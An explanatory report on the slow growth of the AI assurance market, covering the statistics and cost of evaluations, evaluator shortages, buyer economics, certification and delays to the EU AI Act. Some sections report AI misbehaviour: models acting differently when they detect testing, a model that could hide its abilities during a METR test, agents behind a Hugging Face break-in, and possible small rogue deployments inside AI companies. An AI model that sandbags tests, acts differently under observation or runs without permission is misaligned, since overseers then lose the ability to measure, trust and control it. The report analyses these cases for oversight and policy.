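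An evaluator who sees no failures in 300 runs can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 100. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 runs without a failure. At an illustrative price of $5 a run, those runs would cost $150,000, and the evaluator would have to repeat them for each new model.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean runs needed | Cost at $5 a run | Cost for six releases a year |
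|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | $1,500 | $9,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | $15,000 | $90,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | $150,000 | $900,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | $15 million | $90 million |

These figures cover one kind of failure and assume the agent never fails during testing. If it fails once, the evaluator needs about 47,400 runs to support the same claim of 1 in 10,000, which raises the cost to $237,000. Long tasks cost far more. If every run used the full $10,000 that METR allowed, 30,000 runs would cost $300 million.

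Even a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 may not reassure a large company. A chatbot that receives 10 million requests a day could stay below that rate and still fail almost 1,000 times a day.

The runs also have to be independent. If an evaluator reaches 30,000 runs by repeating 300 tasks 100 times each, and the agent's success depends almost entirely on the task, the repeats add little information. The evidence is then closer to 300 runs than to 30,000, and supports a claimed failure rate of about 1 in 100. Testers who deliberately look for weaknesses can find failures much faster, but their results do not show how often those failures would happen in ordinary use.

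Narrow products are much easier to test. A hospital that wants to know whether a diagnostic system misses fewer than 1 in 100 tumours can try it on 300 scans known to contain a tumour. If the system misses none and the scans resemble those of the hospital's own patients, the hospital can be about 95% confident that the miss rate is below 1 in 100. Immature methods therefore do little to explain slow sales of audits to buyers like this one.

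### Models that behave differently when tested

The arithmetic depends on a model behaving the same way in a test as it does in use. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko reports that in August 2026 researchers at Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, gave models the same tasks while varying who the user appeared to be. The effects on the models' behaviour were small on average, but the models answered more cautiously and reasoned for longer when the user appeared to work at an AI lab. Older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the user, but newer ones no longer do, which makes the behaviour harder for evaluators to spot.

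METR's Beth Barnes explained on the 80,000 Hours podcast how a model could undermine a test of dangerous abilities. A model that writes 20,000 tokens of reasoning before it answers has plenty of room to recognise a METR test from the internet and decide to play down what it can do. If the developer hides that reasoning, an outside evaluator will not see the decision.

A model that usually recognises tests could make the earlier calculation badly misleading. Suppose the file-deleting agent fails in 1 of every 1,000 real jobs but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises 99% of tests. It would then fail in about one of every 100,000 test runs, so an evaluator who ran 30,000 tests would have about a 74% chance of seeing no failures. In that case, the evaluator would report with 95% confidence that the failure rate was below 1 in 10,000, when the true rate was ten times that.

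Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that evaluators need to sample a model's behavior when it does not detect that it is being observed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objected that random samples of a model's interactions do not reveal new problems before they happen. Both points seem right. Samples from ordinary use come too late for a customer who must decide before release, but evaluators could use them to check whether pre-release tests had predicted anything. If evaluators recorded their predictions and compared them with what happened over several releases, buyers would learn which tests are worth paying for.

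The software that runs evaluations belongs at level 8 or 9 on the readiness scale, since developers use it routinely. Using the results to infer that a frontier model won't seriously misbehave is closer to level 3 or 4.

### What a serious investigation costs

Researchers from the non-profits METR and Redwood Research used an estimated $400,000 of credits for OpenAI's models over six days to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, according to *OpenAI’s Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI* (Perrigo, 2026). That is about $67,000 a day before salaries. In a post of October 14, 2026, METR reportedly estimated that a rigorous two-month investigation would cost more than $10 million.

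One such investigation would cost several times the average value added by the UK's 524 AI assurance suppliers in 2024, which was about £1.9 million each. A leading AI developer could afford it, but few other customers could, and most would not need it. A company checking its recruitment software, for example, does not have to reconstruct what hundreds of agents did during a cyberattack.

### Too few evaluators

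More money would not immediately provide enough qualified auditors. Irwin (2026) reports in *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* that too few people have the skills to staff a demanding system of outside audits, and that training more may take longer than many realise. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Irwin that very few people can answer both the technical questions and the related questions about how a company governs itself.

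Someone at METR made a similar complaint in a statement that Haggstrom reproduces in *The situation we are in*. They said that METR and other independent organisations feel "woefully under-resourced" and struggle to build tests fast enough or carry out all the assessments companies and governments request.

The workload could grow quickly. A Massachusetts bill would require independent evaluations of catastrophic risk about every four months. If each took two months, a team could serve only two developers, and at METR's estimated price each developer would pay more than $30 million a year. Most evaluations would presumably be less thorough than that. Nat Purser of AVERI, a non-profit that designs standards for AI audits, told Irwin that ongoing auditing was "a really intensive ask" but probably not insurmountable.

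Britain's assurance industry already employs about 12,500 people, but the UK government says its firms have difficulty finding employees with the full range of skills, which may include machine learning, law, governance and technical standards. Chiodo argues that a team auditing a frontier developer needs an expert for every role on the team that built the model, since only an expert in the same role can check that person's work.

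The shortage of evaluators may be partly a result of weak demand rather than immature technology, since steady, well-paid work would encourage more people to train. But more staff would not stop models from recognising when they are being tested, a problem for which Steinhardt says the field has no solution.

### Getting through the door

An evaluator also needs access to the system. UK assurance firms have told the government that a lack of information about AI systems prevents them from doing their work well. They may need to see training data, the model or records of how the company manages it. Their customers may refuse because they want to protect commercial secrets, put delivering products first, or don't realise how risky their systems are. Some also fear handing over more than the auditor needs and making their systems less secure.

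Chiodo says that an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than an auditor with none. "These auditors need access to people, primarily," he told Krywko.

METR's recent work for Anthropic shows how access affects what reviewers can check. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* as relatively lightweight. They relied solely on the company's internal report, so they could judge whether Anthropic's argument made sense but could not check the facts it relied on.

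METR saw extensive private data when it reviewed another part of the same risk report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

People outside Anthropic cannot fully check that conclusion. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the evidence could help competitors. METR added that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Giving evaluators better access can therefore reveal a disagreement without settling it, and the public still has to trust the evaluator's account of much of the evidence.

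Evaluators' access to leading AI companies is improving. In October 2026, Anthropic gave METR researchers the same access to its internal systems as its employees have (Abdullahi, 2026, *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*). According to Irwin, six researchers received this access.

Earlier in the year, METR had also studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In a progress report, METR (2026) concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation. This is the best evidence against the claim that evaluators cannot yet say anything useful about frontier models. But METR also expected more robust rogue deployments to become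 much more plausible within months, so a buyer could not have relied on the finding for long.

These arrangements are hard for an ordinary assurance firm to copy. Developers are willing to give METR access because of its reputation, but a start-up has to ask for confidential information before showing that it can keep such information secure.

### Do 38% of governance tools use flawed metrics?

The British government also warns that some assurance tools on the market do not reduce risk effectively. It cites a report from the World Privacy Forum, a non-profit research group, and says that as many as 38% of AI governance tools may use metrics that could cause harm. If more than a third of the products on sale had this flaw, buyers would have good reason to avoid the market.

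The original report, *Risky Analysis* (2023), does not support such a broad claim about products. The World Privacy Forum reviewed 18 tools from governments and international organisations, not a sample of commercial products. Many were guidance documents, questionnaires or frameworks, although some included software. The 38% is about seven of the 18 tools, so one more or one fewer would have changed the figure by more than five percentage points.

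The report's criticisms are still useful. One concerns the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb from American employment law that flags possible discrimination when one group's selection rate is less than 80% of another's. An employer that hired 50% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants would fail, because 35 is 70% of 50. The World Privacy Forum objected to tools that apply the rule in other countries and to other kinds of decision, uses it was not designed for. It also criticised the use of SHAP and LIME, two popular methods for estimating which pieces of information most influenced an AI system's decision. Both can give misleading explanations of complex models.

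Software companies often build products around official guidance and could copy these weaknesses from it. Finding out how many do would require a study of commercial tools. The 38% figure is a reason to question official advice, but it is weak evidence of how many products on sale are faulty.

### Auditing the company instead of the model

One reply to this case is that many audits do not require a new science of AI behaviour. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) defines an audit as a systematic, independent and evidence-based evaluation, typically of whether an organisation complies with standards, regulations or ethical guidelines set in advance. An auditor can check whether a company ran the tests it promised, who approved the release, and whether staff recorded and followed up incidents. The evidence is documents, computer logs and interviews, much as in audits of financial controls or information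 security.

The reply is strong, and lawmakers have already acted on it. In 2026, Illinois passed a law that requires audits of whether AI developers keep their own promises. But Bramwell (2026) notes in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* that the profession the law relies on does not yet exist.

A company's promises have to be precise before anyone can audit them. An auditor can easily check "we run these 12 tests in the month before each release", but "we test our models regularly" is too vague to check. Cotra complains that AI companies rarely make structured, standardised claims about risk that an outsider could confirm or refute. *Can AI be Auditable?* cites the accounting scholar Michael Power's observation that auditing is partly a process of "making things auditable". Demand for audits might therefore lead companies to write clearer promises and keep better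 records.

Checking some promises also depends on measuring what models can do, which is the original scientific problem. If a company promises to add safeguards when its models can speed up AI research by a certain amount, an auditor has to know whether the models have reached that point. When METR examined whether Anthropic had applied its own policy correctly, it had extensive access to the company's data but could conclude only that crossing the early-warning threshold was plausible.

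Buyers who want evidence of good management can already use a procedural audit. But even a perfect result would leave open the most important question, whether the model is dangerous, because a company can fully comply with a weak safety policy. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology warns in *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem* that audits risk becoming "checkbox exercises that provide false confidence".

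### Using AI to test AI

AI can also do some of the work that makes evaluations slow and expensive, such as writing new tasks to replace those that are no longer useful, running thousands of tests and reading the results. The Hugging Face investigation would hardly have been possible without AI. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reports that the agents left behind about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and about 1.2 million fragments of files. If the transcripts averaged 1 million tokens, they would contain nearly a billion words. A person reading full-time at 250 words a minute would need more than 30 years to read them.

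METR's investigators therefore had AI models read the material. They repeatedly asked OpenAI to raise the limit on how much text the models could process, from 40 million tokens a minute to 400 million by their last visit. Using models this way may ease the shortage of evaluators, but it replaces some of the spending on wages with a large computing bill.

Investigators who rely on AI to read the evidence also can't be sure it has done so correctly. METR's own report described the agents it relied on as often unreliable, and Perrigo reports that the researchers warned that depending on AI could have weakened their investigation. Human reviewers can check a sample of the AI's work. If they read 300 random passages that the AI had marked as harmless and found no mistakes, they could be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such passages were wrongly marked. But if the AI had marked a million passages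 as harmless, nearly 10,000 could still be wrongly marked, possibly including the message that explained why the agents attacked.

Some tasks are much safer to automate than others. If an AI reports that a model has broken into a test server, a person can confirm it by looking at the server, but there is no similar way to check a report that nothing was wrong. METR's team used credits for OpenAI's own models, so it could have missed a weakness shared by the agents under investigation and the models reading their transcripts.

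## The case that weak demand is the main obstacle

Even a safety tool that works perfectly needs customers who will gain more from it than it costs. People who blame weak demand argue that such customers are scarce. If they are right, improving filters and evaluations will not by itself create a large market.

Frontier Economics, a consultancy that studied Britain's AI assurance market for the UK government, makes this argument most systematically. It concluded that the market was below its potential and identified four barriers: information asymmetries, positive externalities, uncertainty in the AI market and coordination failure. Economists call these market failures because they can prevent sales that would leave people better off overall.

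### Four market failures

An information asymmetry exists when the seller knows the quality of a product and the buyer can't tell. A bank comparing two audit firms can see their prices and brochures, but it can't easily see how carefully each one works.

A positive externality is a benefit to people outside the transaction. If a lender buys a tool that stops its AI from wrongly rejecting loan applications, much of the benefit goes to the applicants. The lender has little reason to count their gains when it decides what the tool is worth.

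Uncertainty in the AI market affects both sellers and buyers of assurance. Companies need assurance only if they use AI, so DSIT calls assurance a "derivative product". An audit firm has to guess how quickly its customers will adopt AI, and for what, before it can decide how many auditors to train. A customer that may replace its AI system next year doesn't know how long a tool made for the current one will be useful.

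Coordination failure occurs when everyone would gain by acting together but nobody gains by acting first. Customers have no reason to ask for a certificate that few auditors hold, and without that demand, auditors have no reason to earn it.

Frontier reached its list partly by deduction. It interviewed stakeholders, who suggested that supply lagged behind possible demand and that both were below their potential, then used economic theory and the market's characteristics to explain why. This approach can show that the four failures are plausible, but not how many sales each one prevents. Frontier also appears to have worked quickly. Contracts Finder (2023), the government's register of contracts, lists a £159,725 contract with Frontier for work on AI assurance, apparently this study. The contract ran for less than four months and ended in March 2024.

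Weak demand could be the main obstacle even if supply lagged behind "possible demand", because that phrase seems to mean what companies might buy if the barriers disappeared. The interviews do not show that companies were trying to buy assurance in 2024 and failing to find any.

### Complaints about demand since 2022

The British government had heard about weak demand before it hired Frontier. In CDEI's *Industry temperature check* (2022), the government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation summarised a year of roundtables, interviews and an online survey. Respondents in three industries chose the most pressing barriers to using AI assurance, and CDEI ranked the answers. These are five of the twelve barriers it listed:

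| Barrier | Recruitment | Finance | Connected and automated vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lack of knowledge or skills | High | High | High |
| Lack of demand | High | Medium | High |
| Lack of awareness of assurance techniques | Medium | High | Low |
| Regulatory uncertainty | Not identified | High | Low |
| No way to gain recognition for assurance work | Not identified | Low | High |

Lack of demand was a high-priority barrier in two of the three industries, while regulatory uncertainty was a high priority only in finance. That favours the demand explanation, although CDEI warned that it had fewer responses for recruitment. Lack of knowledge ranked even higher, but it contributes to weak demand. CDEI found that many senior managers had never heard of responsible AI and so did not budget for it.

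Two years later, many companies still did not know what they could buy. DSIT's 2024 report drew on a survey of 1,347 business leaders in seven industries. Nearly all knew about risk assessments (98%) and performance testing (94%), which companies also use for many other purposes. Only 62% knew about bias audits, and 35% about red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. A firm that sells red teaming therefore has to explain the service to most potential customers before it can persuade them to buy it.

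In 2026, Partnership on AI's *Demand and Incentives for External AI Assurance* concluded that demand for independent assurance still does not reflect its value. The organisation, a non-profit whose members include companies and civil society groups, found that companies seek outside assurance because of regulation, legal liability or market expectations. It expects demand to grow as assurance improves and more people understand AI's risks.

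Pratt's *Can Assurance Help Build AI Systems That We Can Trust?* gives Partnership on AI's four reasons why demand has stalled. Companies lack clear guidance on what regulators expect, know little about what independent assurance can offer, know little about the risks of new AI systems, and worry about exposing confidential technology to outsiders. Only one of these reasons concerns the law, so clearer regulation alone would probably not be enough.

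Pratt also reports two polls from a workshop on AI assurance in Glasgow. In one, 52% of attendees named low demand as one of the biggest gaps in the field. The other asked which policies would help most, and 46% of 76 respondents chose legislation while 41% chose greater transparency, such as public registers of AI uses and incident reports, a difference of about four people. A workshop on assurance also attracts people who sell it, and they may be more likely to call demand low because they want more customers.

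Some people in the industry say that demand is already strong. Emma Logan of BCS, the chartered institute for IT, told a conference in September that organisations were "becoming desperate for assurance" (O'Sullivan, 2026, *AI industry needs to 'professionalise', says deputy president of Britain's chartered institute*). In June, the technology trade association techUK described investors who require evidence of assurance before they invest, and procurement teams that are beginning to write AI governance into contracts (techUK, 2026, *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step*).

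BCS and techUK are both helping to build an AI assurance profession, and neither gave figures showing that spending had risen. Their accounts are also compatible with weak sales, because a company can badly want assurance but not buy any if it doesn't know whose to trust. techUK comes close to saying this when it argues that there is an appetite for assurance but no profession that could credibly satisfy it.

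### When buyers cannot judge quality

"The Market for 'Lemons'" (1970), a paper about used cars by the economist George Akerlof, showed how such doubts can shrink or even destroy a market. The owner of a used car knows whether it is reliable, but a buyer doesn't, so buyers offer only what an average car is worth. That is too little for the owners of good cars, who keep them. The average car still on sale is now worse, so buyers offer less, and the owners of the next-best cars keep theirs too. In the extreme case nobody trades, even though many buyers would pay a fair price for a good car.

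The same thing could happen to audits. Suppose a careful audit of a recruitment system costs £80,000 and is worth £100,000 to the customer, while a careless one costs £20,000 and is worth nothing. If half the firms are careful and customers cannot tell which, an audit is worth £50,000 on average and no sensible customer will pay more. A careful firm would lose £30,000 on every job at that price, so it either leaves the market or becomes careless. Once customers realise that only careless firms remain, they stop buying. Nobody sells careful audits, even though each one would have produced a gain of £20,000.

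Some of the conditions for this exist in AI assurance. The companies that CDEI consulted often preferred outside assurance because it is impartial, but they doubted that it was consistent and robust. Each provider might use its own metrics, which made providers hard to compare. In 2025 the UK government still described the quality of assurance on sale as unclear, and said customers would struggle to judge the certificates that some assurance professionals already hold.

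Akerlof's argument implies that careful firms will leave the market, but nobody has shown that this is happening. DSIT found signs of growth at 80% of Britain's specialist assurance firms. Doubts about quality may therefore be keeping the market smaller than it would otherwise be, but not destroying it.

Akerlof's problem can also arise between a company and its customers. Job applicants usually cannot tell whether an employer has had its recruitment software carefully audited, so the employer gains little credit for paying for a good audit. Makers of connected and automated vehicles seem to have had this problem in 2022, when they ranked the lack of recognition for assurance work as a high priority. In focus groups for DSIT's report, members of the public said they looked for shortcuts, such as a familiar brand or a quality mark, when deciding whether to trust a technology. Without a quality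 mark that people recognise, a little-known company has no easy way to benefit from a good audit.

Akerlof described several remedies for markets where buyers cannot judge quality, including guarantees, brand names and licences. A guarantee works because only the seller of a good product can afford to offer one. But most specialist assurance firms are small. DSIT estimated that Britain's 84 specialists had a combined value added of £360 million, or about £4.3 million each, so a single £5 million payout would exceed the average firm's value added for a year. Brand names are easier for customers to rely on, but they favour established organisations such as BSI or Deloitte over a start-up that may have a better tool.

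The argument also assumes that sellers know how good their own products are. This is reasonable for an audit firm, which knows how many days it spent on a job and who did the work, but less so for the maker of a filter, who may know no more than the customer about how often it will wrongly flag a chemist's questions. When neither side knows, buyers can't learn anything from a certificate until someone has tested the filter. Slow sales are then due as much to immature technology as to weak demand.

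### A buyer's calculation

Even a customer who could judge quality perfectly might refuse a tool that is worth having. Suppose a company's AI system has a 2% chance each year of a serious failure, which would cost the company £5 million and other people £15 million. A tool that costs £150,000 a year would cut this chance to 1%.

On average, the tool prevents 1% of each loss. That saves the company £50,000 a year and other people £150,000. The tool costs £150,000, so society would gain £50,000 overall if the company bought it. But the company refuses because it would pay £150,000 to save itself only £50,000. The benefit to other people is the positive externality on Frontier's list.

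A law that made the company pay for all the harm would raise the tool's value to £200,000, and the company would buy it. But if only half of the tools on sale worked and the company could not tell which, a tool chosen at random would be worth £100,000. The company would again refuse to buy, even though it would have to pay the full £20 million if its system failed.

| | Company knows the tool works | Half the tools work, and the company can't tell which |
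|---|---|---|
| Company pays only for its own losses | Worth £50,000: refuses | Worth £25,000: refuses |
| Company pays for all the harm | Worth £200,000: buys | Worth £100,000: refuses |

The company buys the tool only when it is liable for all the harm and has proof that the tool works. Governments that want companies to buy safety tools may therefore need to provide for both. If a government acted on liability alone, this company would not buy unless at least 75% of the tools on sale worked, because 75% of £200,000 is the £150,000 price.

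When the company is liable but can't tell which tools work, it is also right to refuse to buy one. A tool chosen at random would prevent £100,000 of harm a year on average but cost £150,000. A law that forced companies to buy one would waste £50,000 per company per year, so the priority in this case is to find out which tools work.

A single company may not be willing to pay for that either. Suppose a reliable test of one tool costs £100,000. Because half the tools work, the company would need two tests on average to find a good one, which would cost £200,000. Even if it were liable for all the harm, it would gain only £50,000 a year from a working tool, so it would need four years to recover the cost of the tests. By then it might well have replaced its AI system. If 100 such companies shared the tests, each would pay only £2,000. But each would prefer to let the others pay and then read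 the results, so the tests may never happen unless someone organises the companies.

Liability is limited by what a company can pay. A start-up with £2 million in assets could lose at most £2 million, whatever a court ordered. A tool that reduced its chance of failure by one percentage point would be worth about £20,000 to the start-up, less than it would be worth to the larger company even if that company had no liability to others.

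The result also depends on the company's own risk. If the chance of failure were 6% instead of 2%, halving it would reduce the company's own losses by £150,000 a year, which equals the price of the tool. Any company with a higher risk would buy the tool just to protect itself. This may partly explain why DSIT found that demand was most developed in industries that are highly sensitive to risk. Weak demand is therefore a better explanation for slow sales to companies that would bear little of the cost of a failure.

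### Building tools, using free ones or trusting the supplier

A company that doesn't buy a safety tool may still want its AI to be safe. It may build its own tool, use a free one, or assume that its AI supplier has already done the safety work.

Companies with many AI products would spend the most on outside safety tools, but they also have the strongest reason to build their own. Doing so keeps their technology confidential, and they can spread the cost across their products. Suppose an outside tool costs £150,000 a year for each AI product, and a team that could build and maintain an equivalent costs £600,000 a year. A company with one product should buy the tool, but a company with five would save £150,000 a year by building its own.

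Small companies often can't afford either option. Those that CDEI consulted in 2022 suggested a library of free tools, and the government has since supplied some. In 2024 DSIT was developing AI Management Essentials, a free questionnaire for companies to check how they manage AI. Developers can also download free filters such as Llama Guard. A firm that charges for a similar product has to convince customers that its own is better, which is difficult when customers can't judge quality. Free tools could also help sales, since a company that does badly on the questionnaire may pay for advice. Nobody seems to have measured which effect is larger.

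Relying on the supplier to check an AI tool takes the least effort. CDEI found that recruitment companies often bought AI tools from other firms and might assume the supplier had done the necessary checks. Many did not know they might have to monitor the tools themselves. Their assumption is understandable, because the supplier knows far more about how the tool works. But the supplier may have tested it on applicants for different jobs or in a different country, and it cannot see how each customer uses the results.

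Suppliers and in-house teams may also accept more risk than the people their AI affects would like. DSIT notes that such a difference can lead a company to spend the wrong amount on assurance. Members of the public in DSIT's focus groups said they would not trust assurance that came only from a developer with a profit motive.

A company can replace a filter it bought with one it built, but only an outsider can assess the company independently. Its own staff can tell it most of what it wants to know, so it has little reason to pay for an outside assessment unless a regulator, insurer or customer asks for one. This fits Partnership on AI's finding that independent assurance depends on regulation, liability or market expectations. Many companies also treat assurance as something to finish before launch. According to Pratt, assurers say customers request monitoring after release less than any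 other service, though he considers it essential.

Small sales of safety tools suggest that few companies see a reason to pay an outsider for them. They are poor evidence of how much companies care about safety, particularly in the case of large AI developers.

### Certifying people, methods or firms

If customers are not buying because they cannot judge quality, a body they trust could judge it for them. The UK government considered three ways to do this in its 2025 roadmap. A professional body could certify the people who carry out assurance, a certifier could approve the methods they use, or the national accreditation service, UKAS, could assess the firms they work for.

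The government decided to start with professional certification for people who work in AI assurance. Auditors would show that they had the necessary skills and knowledge, and their employers could use this to attract customers. Britain's cybersecurity industry already had a similar system, run by the UK Cyber Security Council, and BCS had called for a register of AI assurance professionals. The roadmap suggests that certification could begin with AI auditors, because auditing is more mature than most other kinds of assurance.

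Certification of methods, which the roadmap calls process certification, would give a quality mark to a procedure such as a bias audit. Customers would know what to expect, and two firms that used the same procedure should reach similar results. But many assurance firms combine several procedures for each client, so they might need several certificates. The process can also be slow and expensive. The government cites a 2021 survey which found that approval under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of computer products, took six months to a year on average and that many firms opted out because of the cost. Experts still disagree about how best to test AI. A certificate might lead customers to think that experts agree, and it could discourage firms from adopting better methods later.

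Accreditation would confirm that a whole firm is competent and impartial. But assurance firms offer such different services that one set of requirements would hardly fit them all, and few suitable technical standards exist. UKAS had begun piloting accreditation in one area, for bodies that certify companies' AI management systems against the international standard ISO/IEC 42001. Like other procedural audits, these certificates do not show whether a particular AI system is safe.

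The government judged that the market was not yet mature enough for process certification or accreditation to deliver their full benefits. That is a reasonable argument for certifying people first, but training them is also difficult. In research for the government, the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, found no clear and accessible route into AI auditing. Firms mostly trained their own auditors because relevant courses were expensive or of little practical use.

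A certificate also shows what an auditor can do, but not how carefully the auditor worked on a particular job. In the earlier example, a careless £20,000 audit could come from a highly qualified person whose employer allowed only two days for the work. A professional body can reduce this risk if it is willing to punish bad work. Partnership on AI recommends that professional associations vet applicants, investigate complaints and remove members where appropriate. *Going pro?* (2025), a report on the assurance profession by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, notes that earlier work also described professional standards as a way to give consumers and regulators confidence.

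The government planned a consortium of professional and standards bodies to prepare for certification. It published the roadmap in September 2025 but launched the consortium only in June 2026. BCS leads the group, whose members include UKAS, BSI and the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), Britain's centre for measurement science. According to BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI*, the consortium will run for an initial year.

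BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly* lists what the consortium should produce in that year, including a voluntary code of ethics with a process for registering people who follow it, a framework of the skills that assurance professionals need, and a description of the information that companies should give them. The consortium will also recommend how the profession should develop, including whether it should certify or register its members.

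techUK's *One year on* (2026) reports that by late September 2026 the consortium was working on the code, the skills framework and the information requirements. A certification scheme would come only after these were finished, so a year after the roadmap appeared, customers still could not use one to choose an auditor.

A government reorganisation may cause further delay. In July a new prime minister redistributed the work of DSIT, the department that had convened the consortium. The UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* assigned AI strategy to the Cabinet Office but did not name a new sponsor for the consortium. There is some continuity, however, because Kanishka Narayan, the minister who launched the consortium, became Minister of State for AI and now attends cabinet (Penketh, *All change in government departments for the tech sector*).

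Even a successful profession would not directly show customers whether a filter or monitoring product works. They need common measurements to judge that and to compare suppliers' claims. NPL is leading a new Centre for AI Measurement to help provide these. If its tests identified the tools that work, companies liable for all the harm their AI caused would have reason to buy them, but many other companies still would not.

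## The case that uncertain regulation is the main obstacle

A law can make companies buy safety tools they would otherwise have little reason to buy. But companies will buy early, and start-ups will build early, only if they expect the law to take effect roughly as written. People who blame uncertain regulation argue that governments have made it risky to count on that. In May 2026 Colorado repealed the first comprehensive state AI law in the US before it took effect. In July the EU postponed the central duties of its AI Act, and the change became law six days before the first of them were due to start.

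### Which rules, when, and what counts as compliance

A firm may not know which rules will cover it, when they will start, or what it must do to comply.

If the scope of a law is unclear, companies cannot tell whether they need a compliance tool. The EU AI Act puts its heaviest duties on high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or critical infrastructure, but it is hard to say exactly which systems count. The European Commission had until February 2, 2026 to publish guidance on this. Andrews's *European Commission misses deadline for AI Act guidance on high-risk systems* reports that the Commission missed that date, though the duties were then due to start in six months.

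Uncertainty about when rules will start to apply hurts sellers most. A start-up that spends £100,000 a month and expects its first sales when a law takes effect needs another £1.6 million to survive a 16-month delay.

A tool is hard to design when it is unclear what counts as compliance. If a law requires an AI system to keep adequate logs, a vendor has to know which events to record and how long to keep the records. A vendor that guesses wrong may have to rebuild its product.

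These doubts compound, so a vendor can be fairly sure about each part of a law and still face roughly even odds on its investment. Suppose it is 80% confident that it has guessed the scope correctly, and equally confident about the date and about what will count as compliance. If the three are independent, the chance that it is right about all of them is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%.

### The value of waiting

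Firms often invest at even odds if the possible gain is large enough. But the economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck explained in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994) why a firm may do better to wait, even when it expects an investment to make money. This can happen when the firm could not get its money back, will know more later and will still be able to invest then. Economists call the benefit of keeping the choice open the option value of waiting.

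Suppose a compliance tool costs £3 million to build. It will earn £8 million if a law applies on time and £1 million if it doesn't, and the odds are even. The tool earns £4.5 million on average, so building it now is worth £1.5 million.

If the firm waits a year, it will know whether the law applies. It will then spend £3 million to earn £8 million if the law applies, a gain of £5 million, and build nothing if it doesn't. The average gain is £2.5 million a year from now, which is worth about £2.3 million today at a discount rate of 10%. The firm therefore waits, even though building now would be profitable on average.

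Competition can reverse this. If waiting would let rivals win some of the customers and cut the firm's earnings from £8 million to £6 million, waiting is worth only about £1.4 million and the firm builds now. It would be indifferent between waiting and building now if the earnings fell to about £6.3 million, so an expected loss of just over a fifth is enough to make it build now.

| Situation | Value of building now | Value of waiting a year | Better choice |
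|---|---|---|---|
| Even odds that the law applies on time | £1.5m | £2.3m | Wait |
| Rivals cut later earnings to £6m | £1.5m | £1.4m | Build |
| 90% chance that the law applies on time | £4.3m | £4.1m | Build |
| Even odds, but the tool earns £2.8m without the law | £2.4m | £2.3m | Build |

With the original earnings, the firm builds now only if it thinks the law has at least an 81% chance of applying on time. A government could therefore get this tool built by making its timetable more believable, without paying a subsidy.

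The last row of the table suggests that legal uncertainty most hurts products built for legal compliance. Software that produces a particular legal document may have no other use, so its maker has reason to wait until the rules are clear. The maker of a filter that protects a chatbot from attack has less reason to wait, because the filter is useful whatever the law requires.

Customers also save money by waiting. If a company needs a £150,000-a-year tool only to comply with the AI Act, a 16-month delay saves it £200,000.

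### How the EU moved its dates

The AI Act became law in August 2024 and gave the makers of most high-risk systems until August 2, 2026 to comply. Their duties include managing risks, keeping logs, protecting systems against attack and running a quality management system. The Act describes these duties in general terms and leaves much of the detail to harmonised standards. A company that follows an officially cited standard is presumed to meet the corresponding duty, so the standards largely determine what a compliance tool has to do.

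The standards were late. The Commission requested them from the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC in May 2023, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing its researchers updated in October 2026. The two bodies missed the original deadline of April 2025 and then an extended deadline in August.

Part of the reason was technical. Bisconti and Galisai (2026), in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, point out that AI is unusually hard to standardise because its behaviour is partly random and depends on data. They also list immature methods as a difficulty. Some of the legal uncertainty therefore comes from the technical problems, since a standards body can't specify a reliable test until someone has developed one.

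In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the duties by up to 16 months, depending on when standards and other support were ready. The proposal at first reduced legal certainty, although Renate Nikolay, a senior Commission official, told a parliamentary committee in January that the extra time would help provide it. Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the AI Act, told Andrews that everybody was "scrambling" to work out whether the existing deadlines would survive. For about eight months, careful companies had to prepare for the August 2026 deadline even though they suspected it would be delayed.

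The final law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), cites the late standards and delays in setting up national authorities as reasons for the postponement. Duties for uses such as hiring moved to December 2, 2027. Duties for AI in products that EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices, moved from August 2027 to August 2, 2028. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a briefing by the law firm A&O Shearman, these fixed dates replaced the Commission's plan to link the start to readiness. Companies now know the dates, but the standards may still not be ready by then.

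The regulation also changed which rules apply. It moved machinery out of the main high-risk regime and required the Commission to write equivalent rules under the EU's machinery law, to apply by August 2028. It narrowed the definition of a safety component, so AI used solely for convenience or efficiency normally falls outside it. By August 2027 the Commission must also specify where other product laws already give enough protection to limit the AI Act's duties. Vendors that sell to manufacturers therefore don't yet know all the rules that will apply by the new date.

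Some compliance sales may never happen. A high-risk system already on the market when the duties start generally has to comply only if its maker later changes its design significantly. Products launched during the extra 16 months may therefore never have to comply, although systems intended for public authorities must do so by August 2030. How many sales are lost depends on how often companies redesign their products, and many AI products change often.

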